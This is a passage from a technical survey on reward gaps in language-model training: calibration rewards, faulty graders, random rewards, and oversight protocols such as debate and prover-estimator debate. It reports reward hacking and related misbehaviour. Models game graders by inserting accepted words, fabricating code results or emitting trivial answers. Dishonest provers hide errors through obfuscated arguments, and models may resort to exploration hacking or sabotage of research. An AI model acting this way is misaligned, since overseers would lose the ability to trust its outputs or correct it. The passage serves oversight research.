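- −q² if it is wrong.

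If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p² − (q − p)².

A model that misstates its confidence by e therefore loses e² on average. Rewards range from −1 to 1, so the loss is e²/2 of the budget, which is 6.8% for an error of 0.37 and 0.045% for an error of 0.03. Because of the p² term, the model also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They trained another copy on 15,000 mathematics problems. They measured calibration by the *expected calibration error*, which they computed by sorting the answers into ten groups by stated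 confidence and averaging the differences between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. Each cell below gives the accuracy and then the calibration error.

| Test questions | Before training | Reward for right answers only | With the Brier rule added |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| Six other datasets | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
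| Mathematics | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Five other datasets | 47.8%, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

(The first two rows are for the model trained on HotpotQA and the last two for the one trained on mathematics.)

The Brier rule made the stated confidence much more accurate and had little effect on the number of right answers. Two other models showed the same pattern on HotpotQA. Calibration improved more for OLMo-2-7B (an error of 0.09 instead of 0.38) than for Qwen3-8B (0.23 instead of 0.36).

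### When giving up pays better than trying

A model can also be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. Under the Brier rule alone, this earns 0, while an honest attempt with probability p of being correct earns −p(1 − p) on average. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only the Brier part of the reward, it ended up giving empty or trivial answers with confidence 0.

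With the reward for right answers included, an honest attempt earns p² and giving up still earns 0. The gap is positive, but for a question that the model gets right one time in ten it is only 0.01, or 0.5% of the budget. If the trainer doubles the weight of the Brier part, an honest attempt earns p(2p − 1), so the gap is negative whenever p is below one half. With a logarithmic rule instead of the Brier rule, giving up earns more whenever p is below about 0.65.

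In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested these rules on a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They found the following accuracies on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| With the Brier rule | 63.2% | 20.3% |
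| With the Brier rule at double weight | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| With the logarithmic rule | 20.2% | 2.0% |

The losses are proportionally largest on hard questions, where giving up is most advantageous. In one case study, the model answered "Unknown" with confidence 0.

But a negative gap did not always change the model's behaviour. On one mathematics dataset, accuracy fell to almost zero under both faulty rules. On another, the double-weight rule had hardly any effect, although the model solved less than a third of the hard problems and would have received more reward by giving up on them. Damani and colleagues found the same inconsistency with the logarithmic rule. The model stopped answering altogether in a toy task where it had to predict a random draw from five options, but it still got 59.5% right on HotpotQA. Good behaviour after training is therefore weak evidence that the reward rule is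 sound.

### Whether the remaining error comes from a flat loss

The loss from a misstatement of size e is e², which is almost zero near the truth, so training might stall there. The following original calculation uses the gap-to-noise ratio to predict when this should happen.

Suppose two responses contain the same answer, one with the true confidence p and the other with p + e. If the answer is right, the second response earns about 2e(1 − p) more. If it is wrong, the second earns about 2ep less. The difference has a mean of −e² and a standard deviation of 2e√(p(1 − p)), so the gap-to-noise ratio is

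e / (2√(p(1 − p))),

and the trainer needs about 4p(1 − p)/e² comparisons to detect the error. With p = 0.62, that is 7 comparisons for an error of 0.37, about 94 for an error of 0.1, and about 1,050 for an error of 0.03.

Another payment rule would not help, because all smooth rules that reward honesty have the same gap-to-noise ratio near the truth. As in the section on counting, let D(p) be the payment for a right answer minus the payment for a wrong one. Misstating p by a small amount e lowers the expected payment by half the slope of D times e². The standard deviation of the difference in payment is the slope of D times e√(p(1 − p)), so the slope cancels in the ratio.

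Damani and colleagues' training set contained 20,000 questions. If the model overstated its confidence by 0.03 on every question, the error should have become detectable after 1,000 of them. An error of the same size that affected only a few hundred questions of one type could have persisted.

The calibration error of 0.03 measured on HotpotQA may be due entirely to chance. Even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured error of about 0.03 on the 1,000 test questions, because the share of right answers in each of the ten groups would differ by chance from the group's average confidence.

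A flat loss can't explain the larger errors in the table, because a misstatement of 0.21 lowers the reward by 2.2% of the budget, which about 20 comparisons are enough to detect. The errors on other datasets more likely arose because the model received no rewards on those questions and what it had learned carried over imperfectly. Qwen3-8B still had an error of 0.23 on the dataset it was trained on, possibly because its stated confidences varied too little. If a model almost always states a confidence of 95%, the trainer has few lower statements to compare it with.

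The best evidence that training can respond to a very small reward gap comes from an experiment with known probabilities. Bereket and Leskovec assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories, gave each category its own probability of "yes", and rewarded a very simple model by the logarithmic rule. Misstating a probability of 0.5 by 0.01, the smallest step available, lowered the model's expected reward by only 0.0002. The model's calibration error was 0.002 when training did not divide by the spread of the group's rewards and 0.239 when it did. Someone who saw only the larger error could mistake it for the result of a flat loss. With Qwen3-4B and real gene experiments, the error was 0.036 without the division and 0.292 with it.

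Several other causes can leave an error of similar size:

- **The starting point.** Damani and colleagues also took a model already trained for right answers and applied the Brier reward only to the part of its output that discusses and states its confidence. Its calibration error was 0.08 instead of 0.03.
- **A lopsided rule.** Tan and colleagues tested a rule that pays q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. When the true probability is 0.7, stating 0.9 costs 0.130 and stating 0.5 costs 0.047, whereas the Brier rule charges 0.04 for both. Models trained with rules that are harsher on overconfidence generally ended up less overconfident.
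- **Cut-offs.** *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses the logarithmic rule but treats all confidences within a small distance of 0 or 1 as equal, which keeps the penalties finite. Inside those ranges the gap is exactly zero.
- **Chance.** *SanSi* (2026) describes a model that chooses from a list of options and earns a reward for the right one, minus the probability it gave to its choice. On average, this moves the model in the same direction as the Brier rule. Three runs that differed only in their random seed had calibration errors of 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064.

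A trainer can avoid some of the noise by not sampling confidences. *ConfTuner* (2025) computes the model's probability for every confidence level from 0 to 100 and applies the Brier rule to all of them at once, so only the outcome of each question is random.

These experiments measure errors of a few hundredths, far larger than the smallest lies in the counting protocols. So they support the prediction that training makes a prover roughly right, but they don't show whether it could make one exactly right. Researchers also don't know the true probability for any single HotpotQA question, so they can check only averages over many questions, while a rational proof has to give honesty a higher expected reward than lying on each input.

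### The effective gap under a mistaken grader

In most training for reasoning, a program or another model marks each answer as right or wrong. Suppose that this grader accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, and that the model earns 1 when the grader accepts. A right answer then earns t on average and a wrong one earns f, so the reward gap is

t − f.

A perfect grader has a gap of 1. A grader that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a gap of 0.7. The gap is zero if a grader accepts both equally often, and negative if it accepts wrong answers more often. Statisticians call this difference, t − f, *Youden's index*.

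Smaller reward gaps are harder to distinguish from noise. If the grader errs equally often on right and wrong answers, a trainer needs about 5 runs of each answer to detect a gap of 0.3, 50 for a gap of 0.1, and 5,000 for a gap of 0.01.

A trainer who knows t and f can correct the average reward by subtracting f from each reward and dividing the result by t − f. A right answer then earns 1 on average and a wrong one 0. But this only rescales the rewards, so the gap is no easier to detect.

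Grading errors also distort stated confidence. A model rewarded by the Brier rule maximizes its expected reward by stating the probability that the grader will accept its answer, which is f + (t − f)p instead of p. Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA answers by exact text match, which rejects right answers in different wording, and used a language model to judge answers on several of the other datasets. The model trained with the stricter grader was overconfident on the other datasets. Since the difference in graders should have made it seem underconfident there, that difference is probably not the main cause of the error.

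### Experiments with random grading errors

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They checked each program with tests and then reversed some of the verdicts at random. They used GRPO on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and repeated each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

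| Right programs accepted (t) | Wrong programs accepted (f) | Gap | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The larger the gap, the better the result. A gap of −0.1 harmed the model far more than a gap of 0.3 helped it, perhaps because a model can forget how to write correct programs more easily than it can learn to. Rad and colleagues suggest that the length limit on answers may also have contributed. As the model got worse, it may have written more answers that exceeded the limit, and their software gave these a reward of 0 whether or not the program was correct.

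The two graders with a gap of 0.3 had different effects because the model was mostly wrong at first. Under GRPO, the push towards right answers is proportional to the gap divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. For a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, this standard deviation is 0.19 if the grader errs only by rejecting right programs and 0.44 if it errs only by accepting wrong ones, so the push is more than twice as strong in the first case. Rad and colleagues connect the difference to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict better results with the grader that never rejects a right program, and that grader did worse.

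Their theory predicts that training with any positive gap eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect grader, only more slowly. The experiment doesn't settle this, because accuracy was still below that reached with a perfect grader when training stopped. The prediction fails if the trainer penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. By the formula in the last section, ideal training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp((t − f)/b). With b = 0.04, the factor is 12 for a gap of 0.1, but only 1.3 for a gap of 0.01.

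*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grading errors, and the other results on random errors vary widely. In one study, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which leaves an average gap of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% without reversals. With 50% reversed, the average gap is zero, and the model learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, which leaves an average gap of 0.4. Training steps that are safe with a gap of 1 may have been too large for a gap of 0.4, as in the bandit experiments of the last section, but nobody has shown that this was the cause. El Mansouri and colleagues report losses of 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points from random errors, depending largely on the model.

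Lv and colleagues' design also shows how training differs from a formal protocol. On the reversed questions, a wrong answer earned 1 and a right one earned 0. The gap was therefore −1, and this reward rule would fail as a rational proof. The model improved anyway because it applied what it learned from the other 60% of questions to all of them. Good average accuracy after training therefore doesn't show that the honest answer earned more on every question.

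### Errors that a model can exploit

Random grader errors shrink the reward gap by the same amount for every wrong answer. Other errors depend on what the answer looks like, and a model can learn to produce the kind of answer the grader wrongly accepts.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built both kinds of error into a grader for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B for 500 steps. With a perfect grader, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors mostly delayed this rise. A grader that rejected right answers in a common format also mostly delayed it, because the model learned to avoid that format.

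Accepting wrong answers was more harmful. When the grader accepted any answer close enough to the right one, accuracy rose at first and then stopped well below 90%. After about 50 steps, nearly all the model's answers were close enough to be accepted, so right and wrong answers earned the same reward. The Brier rule rewards nearly right answers slightly less than right ones, and more training can use that small difference to improve accuracy.

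In another version, the grader accepted every answer that contained a particular word. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 85.6% with a perfect grader, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". Writing "Certainly" removes the reward for being right but doesn't make the sum harder to work out. To include "python", the model began writing code that it could not run, and then made up the result.

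The effective gap calculated before training does not reveal this. Suppose that 1% of a model's wrong answers contain the word at first. The grader then accepts all right answers and 1% of wrong ones, so the average gap is 0.99. But an honest attempt earns an average reward equal to the model's success rate, say 0.2, while an answer with the word always earns 1. The gap between these two strategies is −0.8.

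Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depends largely on how often the word appears before training and whether answers that contain it tend to be right. Common words that went with wrong answers led to collapse, while rare ones disappeared during training. They also halved the tolerance for nearly right answers by accepting errors in only one direction. The grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but final accuracy was lower, probably because the one-sided reward taught the model to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

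Using a perfect grader on one step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse took one step in two. A rough calculation suggests why. With a perfect grader on one step in ten, a wrong answer containing the word still gets an average reward of 0.9, so an honest attempt gets a higher average reward only if the model is right more than 90% of the time. With one step in two, that threshold falls to 50%.

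Models also exploit grader errors that nobody introduced on purpose. Gupta and Joshi describe a run judged by a language model in which 94% of the outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

Not every flawed grader causes this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines programming tests that are naturally too lenient. The gap was positive on average, and in three model families the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow during training. But nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated in a few tasks that the researchers could identify beforehand.

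A correct rational proof rules out exploitable errors by definition. The collapses are therefore evidence about what happens when a payment rule is wrong, and they don't show that models would ignore a correct one. The experiments also need a perfect grader to measure true accuracy, which the verifier doesn't have for the questions that rational proofs are meant for.

### Improvement under random rewards

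In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with rewards that had nothing to do with its answers. By Gupta and Joshi's account, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when rewards were based on the right answers. The reward gap between right and wrong answers was zero, so an incentive to answer correctly cannot explain the improvement. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

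Researchers have proposed several explanations:

- Shao and colleagues point to *clipping*, a limit on how far one update may change the probability of an output. They argue that, under random rewards, clipping strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of program code, which happens to suit these problems.
- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly made problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The paper also finds that the standard chat format lowers this model's accuracy, so that much of the apparent gain is adaptation to the format.
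- *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.
- *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disagrees with the first two. It finds the effect of clipping too small to teach the model anything and reports gains for models outside the Qwen family. In its account, random rewards mainly make the outputs less varied, which helps a model that is already strong.
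- *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) emphasises the starting model and the prompt. Its experiments include training an OLMo-2 model on random text with random rewards, and the outcome depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came with the text.

These explanations are partly compatible, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Wrong rewards can look almost as harmless. In a study that Gupta and Joshi attribute to Zhu and Kang, the answer key for every question was one of the model's own wrong answers. Accuracy averaged over five benchmarks still ended only 9.8 points lower than with the right keys.

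An increase in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the reward caused it, particularly for Qwen models, which 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used. A better test is to repeat the training with a grader that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. When Rad and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-3B, the model gained 0.6 points, compared with 8.0 under the perfect grader. For that model and those programming problems, the difference in reward between right and wrong programs accounts for nearly all the improvement.

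## Debate and single-prover oversight: how much honest play earns

Many tasks, such as drafting a legal contract or planning research, have no answer key, and only people can judge the results. Checking every step of a long piece of work would take them too long. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei therefore proposed *debate*, in which two AI models argue about an answer and a human judge decides who wins. Developers would train the models on the outcomes. As in a rational proof, a weak verifier sets a strong prover's payments, and the incentive to play honestly depends on how much more honest play earns than the best dishonest play.

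### When training stops short of the best strategy

The designers of these games want training to end in an *equilibrium*, where no player can earn more by changing its own strategy. Training usually stops earlier, at best in an *approximate equilibrium*, where no player can gain more than some small amount e by such a change.

Suppose a prover earns 0.60 by being honest and 0.50 by lying, so the reward gap g is 0.10, and training brings it within e of its maximum reward. If e is 0.15, the prover can lie every time, because that lowers its reward by only 0.10. If e is 0.01, it can still lie one time in ten, which lowers its average reward by only 0.01. In general, it can lie with any probability up to e/g. A gap larger than e rules out constant lying, but keeping lies to at most 1% requires a gap at least a hundred times e. With partial totals for 1,024 numbers, e could then be at most 1/51,200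 of the budget.

If e is an average over many questions, the prover can also choose to lie where the gap is smallest. If the gap is 0.001 on one question in twenty, lying on all of those questions lowers its average reward per question by only 0.00005.

An opponent that has not finished learning makes this worse. Suppose an honest prover earns at least 0.60 against any opponent, and the best opponent holds a prover that lies with probability δ to 0.60 − δg. In an approximate equilibrium, the prover earns at least 0.60 − e, since it could otherwise gain more than e by becoming honest. It also earns at most 0.60 − δg + e, since the opponent may be e short of its best play. Therefore

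δ ≤ 2e/g.

With a gap of 0.10 and e = 0.01, the prover can now lie one time in five.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which honest models need only polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, human judges always give the same answer to the same question. The prover writes out every step of its reasoning, the opponent points to one step, and the verifier checks only that step. If the final answer is wrong, at least one step is wrong, and an honest opponent can find it by redoing the work. The side that defends the right answer therefore always wins. If a win pays 1, a loss pays 0 and the prover chooses which answer to defend, the reward gap against an honest opponent is 1, the whole budget.

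Human judges often disagree, so the second version uses probabilities. In the paper's example, a model reviews studies on caffeine and learning. If it leaves out a study because of flawed methods, it must state how likely a human rater is to agree, say 3/4. If the opponent challenges this figure, the verifier asks many raters, and the prover wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4. If the opponent never challenges a step, random draws with the stated probabilities determine the result.

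In this version, an honest prover wins with probability at least 3/5, and a dishonest one wins with probability at most 2/5 against an honest opponent, so the gap is at least 1/5. It can't be close to 1 in a single debate, because the theorem only requires the underlying reasoning to reach the right answer with probability above 2/3. A majority vote over about 130 debates would raise the gap to 0.98. If only a "yes" comes with an argument that people could check, the verifier has to pay a flat 1/2 for "no", which lowers the gap for a single debate to 1/10.

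#### How much depends on the judge

In the second version, the number of ratings the verifier needs to settle a challenge is proportional to K², where K measures how strongly single judgements affect the final result. If the probability of every judgement shifts by at most s, the probability of a final "yes" shifts by less than Ks. The number of ratings doesn't grow with the length of the argument as long as K stays fixed, but with the constants in the published protocol it is about 20 million even for K = 1. Those constants were probably chosen more to simplify the proof than because the protocol needs them.

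The definition of K also shows how much bias the method can tolerate. Before the debate, the probabilities of a "yes" for true and false claims differ by at least 1/3. If human judgements are biased by up to s, this difference can shrink to 1/3 − 2Ks, where K can be as large as the number of steps. For K = 1, a bias of five percentage points leaves a difference of at least 0.23. For K = 10, a bias of 1.7 percentage points can remove the difference entirely.

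In the simplest version, random mistakes by the judge do limited harm. If the judge errs on the checked step with probability v, the reward gap falls from 1 to 1 − 2v, so a 10% error rate leaves a gap of 0.8. A consistent mistake is much worse. Suppose human judges always get one particular step wrong and the final answer depends on it. A dishonest prover can give the wrong answer they accept at that step and reason correctly everywhere else. The opponent then can't point to any step that the judge would reject, so the dishonest prover always wins, even if the judge is right about every other step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when judges give wrong answers to some questions.

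### Prover-estimator debate

In doubly-efficient debate, the prover has to write out the complete argument. *Recursive debate* avoids this by having the prover split its claim into a few subclaims. The opponent picks one to dispute, and they repeat the process on that subclaim until a human can judge what remains.

A dishonest prover can exploit this by hiding its error where neither side can find it. Suppose it claims a large number is prime, when a quick test shows the number is composite. It splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both sides know that one of these subclaims is false, but the opponent would have to factor the number to find out which, and that may be infeasible. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it arose spontaneously in early experiments with human debaters. If the opponent picks one of q subclaims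 at random in each of d rounds, it finds the error with probability 1/qᵈ. For ten subclaims and six rounds, that is one in a million.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) replaces the opponent with an *estimator*, which only has to state probabilities. The game below uses a constant ρ, which the next subsection explains.

1. The prover answers "yes" or "no", and the estimator states the probability that "yes" is right. The verifier draws an answer with that probability and pays the prover 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if it matches the prover's.
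2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low (+1), about right (0) or too high (−1), and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator states a joint probability distribution for the answers to the subclaims. The verifier draws a set of answers from it and works out whether they make the original claim true (1) or false (0). In round k, counting down from d to 1, it pays the prover

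   (+1, 0 or −1) × (result − earlier probability) / ρᵏ.

4. The prover picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with it.
5. At the end, a human judges the last small claim, and the verifier pays by the same formula without dividing, using the human's judgement as the result.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

In the example with the composite number, the estimator can assign probability 0 to the number being prime and probability 1/10 to each of the ten subclaims being the only false one. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover earns nothing from the first split. The prover also can't expect to gain by disputing one of the subclaims, because it has no better estimate than the estimator's 9/10 that the subclaim is true, so the estimator avoids losing without finding the factor.

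An honest prover can profit from an estimator that misstates probabilities. If the estimator is wrong about the main claim, its figures for the subclaims must either contradict its first estimate or be wrong as well. The prover follows the largest error down until the estimator contradicts itself or a human judgement exposes it. Payments grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so the final gain outweighs any earlier losses. The estimator therefore does best against an honest prover by being honest too, and the prover then earns exactly 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. If the prover is right only with probability c, a good enough estimator can hold it to

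c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a small allowance that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. A prover that is always wrong therefore expects at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ − η less than an honest one.

#### Why the size of the argument matters

The constant ρ limits how much errors can grow from one level to the next. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most s, the answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρs. An early version of the paper used a different definition, which led to an error in the main theorem. The July 2026 revision corrects the error.

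Suppose each claim has ten subclaims, all of them true. If the claim holds when at least six of them are true, the estimator has to get five wrong to overturn it. The probability of this is at most 2s, so ρ is 2. If the claim needs nine true subclaims, ρ is 5, and if it needs all ten, ρ is 10. The table below gives 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ for arguments of different sizes.

| What each claim needs | 100 basic steps | 10,000 basic steps | 1 million basic steps |
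|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 subclaims | 1/8 | 1/32 | 1/128 |
| 9 of 10 subclaims | 1/125 | 1/3,125 | 1/78,125 |
| all 10 subclaims | 1/1,000 | 1/100,000 | 1/10,000,000 |

(The normalised gap is smaller by a factor of about two to four, because total payments to the prover can be negative as well as positive.)

The method works well for conclusions that rest on a lot of partly redundant evidence. It doesn't help with a mathematical proof in which every step is necessary. If one of a million steps hides an error, even an ordinary recursive debate that picks subclaims at random finds it with probability 1/1,000,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could handle mathematical subclaims with a proof checker such as Lean. If an argument is unstable, an honest prover may earn too little, and the protocol then fails to confirm some true claims. The limit on what a liar can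 earn still holds, so the protocol doesn't reward false claims instead.

#### How close training has to come

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in an approximate equilibrium, where neither player can gain as much as ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ by changing its strategy, the prover is right with probability above 1 − 5ε. The two players' slack accounts for 2ε of the 5ε, as in the two-strategy example. The estimator's limited computing power accounts for another ε, and questions on which honest play might fail account for the remaining 2ε.

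Being right on at least 95% of questions requires ε = 0.01. With a million basic steps, training must then come within 0.00008 of an equilibrium if ρ = 2, and within about 0.0000001 if ρ = 5.

The theorem also requires two conditions to each hold on all but a share ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of the questions: the arguments are stable, and the prover knows the answers to all its subclaims. In the example with ρ = 2, each condition may fail on only 0.008% of questions. The limit is this strict because an honest prover earns only 1/128 of a unit on a normal question but might lose a full unit on a question where honest play fails.

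The estimator may also need a lot of computing power. The paper's upper bound for this example is about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, ignoring a constant factor and the length of the question. Each operation may involve a query to the prover. The bound grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per claim, so splitting each claim into fewer subclaims would reduce it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a useful training signal after about ρᵈ debates, which is 64 in this example. Noise can raise this number. If the payments have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error falls to the prover's 1/128 only after about 1,500 debates. The theorem also assumes that the estimator adapts to a fixed prover, so the paper recommends updating the estimator several times for each prover update.

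### One prover instead of two

Debate needs two models of similar ability, at least one of which has a reason to expose the other's errors. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, consider this requirement unrealistic and design protocols with a single prover. The prover performs a long computation that repeatedly consults a human judge or a database, but the verifier consults the same source only a few times.

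Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no such protocol can work for every computation of this kind. If the result depends on every answer, a verifier that checks only a few will probably miss a false one, as it would with a sum. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore restrict the computation or the source.

#### Results that survive a few wrong answers

The first restriction is to *robust* computations, whose result stays the same if up to a certain share of the answers change. Suppose a model has obtained 10,000 human judgements, and the result is robust to changes in 5% of them. In the simplest protocol,

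1. the prover sends a short cryptographic hash that commits it to all 10,000 questions and answers,
2. it proves cryptographically that these answers lead to the claimed result,
3. the verifier picks 40 of them at random and puts the same questions to the judge.

If at most 5% of the answers are false, the claimed result is still correct. If more than 5% are false, the probability that all 40 checks succeed is at most 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%. An honest prover always passes, so the protocol has completeness 1. The paper states the soundness as 1/2, which leaves a wide margin for failures of the cryptography.

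Suppose the prover receives a reward of 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects. An honest prover earns 1 whether the correct answer is yes or no, because reversing the result of a robust computation leaves it robust, so either answer can be proved when it is correct. A dishonest prover earns at most 1/2 on average by the stated bound, so the reward gap is at least 1/2. The direct calculation gives a gap of about 0.87, and 90 checks would raise it to 0.99.

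The guarantee covers only provers with limited computing power. Chen, Kalai and Xi also give protocols that work against unlimited provers, but these need many more rounds and more verifier time. The soundness error of these protocols is 2^(−t), where the verifier chooses t and the number of checks grows in proportion to it. For t = 10, the gap is 0.999 of the budget.

In all of these protocols, unlike in prover-estimator debate, the gap doesn't shrink as the argument grows. The important quantity is instead the share of answers that can change without affecting the result, which may be tiny. Both this paper and the 2023 paper on debate use legal contracts as an example, and a single bad clause can ruin a contract. If all 10,000 passages must be right, the verifier has to check practically all of them.

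The paper suggests making tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This reduces random mistakes but doesn't solve the problem with contracts. With five people per passage, there are 50,000 answers, and changing three answers about one passage can still reverse its verdict and ruin the contract. The result is robust to only two changes in 50,000, and the protocol's formula requires 50,000 checks.

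The judge must also be consistent. Suppose the judge gives a different answer 5% of the time when asked the same yes-or-no question again. An honest prover then passes all 40 checks with a probability of only about 0.13, and a prover with 5% false answers passes with a probability of about 0.02. The gap falls from 0.87 to about 0.11. The verifier could tolerate a few mismatches, but it would need more checks to tell the two provers apart.

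#### Sources with a simple mathematical structure

The second restriction is to sources whose answers fit a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes all the answers. The verifier picks a random point, gets both polynomials' values there and consults the source once. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so this one check exposes false answers almost every time. The computation doesn't have to be robust, and paying the prover for acceptance gives a reward gap of nearly the whole budget.

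This protocol seems better suited to databases than to human judges, because a random point almost never corresponds to a real question. The polynomial for a database still has a value at such a point, but a person can't judge a meaningless input.

Chen, Kalai and Xi report no experiments. They leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough and whether the protocols would be efficient in practice.

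### What a safety case would have to show

All these gaps describe incentives, so a developer who relies on them also has to show that training responded to them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might do this. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper's safety case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results.

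They assume that training reaches an approximate *global* equilibrium, in which neither model could gain much by switching to any other strategy, including one very different from its own. They do not give a figure for how close training must come. They divide the assumption into three claims:

- Models that play such an equilibrium exist and don't need unrealistic computing power. A mathematical proof would have to establish this.
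- Training has settled down. The evidence would be that further training brings little improvement and that the outputs look reasonable.
- The models have not settled on a much worse strategy than they could have found. Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence for this.

When the reward gap is small, evidence that training has settled is only weak evidence that the prover is honest. With a gap of 1/128, a prover could lie on every question and still earn within 0.01 of its best possible reward. A developer who sees no possible improvement larger than 0.01 can't rule this out.

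For the third claim, Buhl and colleagues worry most about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying some high-reward strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For instance, a dishonest model might never try an honest answer, so the developer would never see how much more reward honesty brings. One test they propose is to freeze the prover, train the estimator further and see whether the prover's reward falls. This would directly measure how far the estimator was from its best play, but it gives less evidence about how much reward the prover could have received. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of reliable guarantees against exploration hacking a major gap in their case.

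The case also depends on how many errors the setting can tolerate. It assumes that every remaining error does as much harm as possible, and that the developer keeps training the agent during use so that the error rate doesn't rise. If an agent takes 1,000 actions before a reset and 5% of them are wrong, the case holds only if sabotage needs clearly more than 50 bad actions to succeed. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques".

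### What experiments have measured

Many debate experiments measure how often the judge picks the right answer. If one debater defends the right answer and the other a wrong one, this accuracy is also the honest side's win rate w. With a payment of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, honest play earns w and dishonest play earns 1 − w, so the measured gap is 2w − 1. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a gap of 0.2, which equals the gap guaranteed for doubly-efficient debate with judges who disagree.

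According to Buhl and colleagues, debate has improved accuracy in several experiments where the debaters had information that the judge lacked. As of May 2025, it had not done so in experiments where the judge knew as much or nearly as much as the debaters. Most of the experiments used questions from a single reading-comprehension dataset and simple debates with little recursion, so they provide little evidence about how the reward gap changes as arguments grow.

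Two newer papers report results that favour debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) finds that sincere debaters are more persuasive, which helps the judge only when their beliefs are correct. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) finds that debate makes models less likely to exploit flaws in the reward when another AI model provides the feedback.

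A measured win rate also depends on how good the dishonest debaters are. The theorems compare honest play with the best possible dishonest play, so an experiment with weak dishonest debaters would overstate the gap. Small gaps are also hard to measure. A gap of 1/128 corresponds to an honest win rate of 50.4%, and it takes about 16,000 debates to bring the standard error down to that 0.4-point advantage over 50%.
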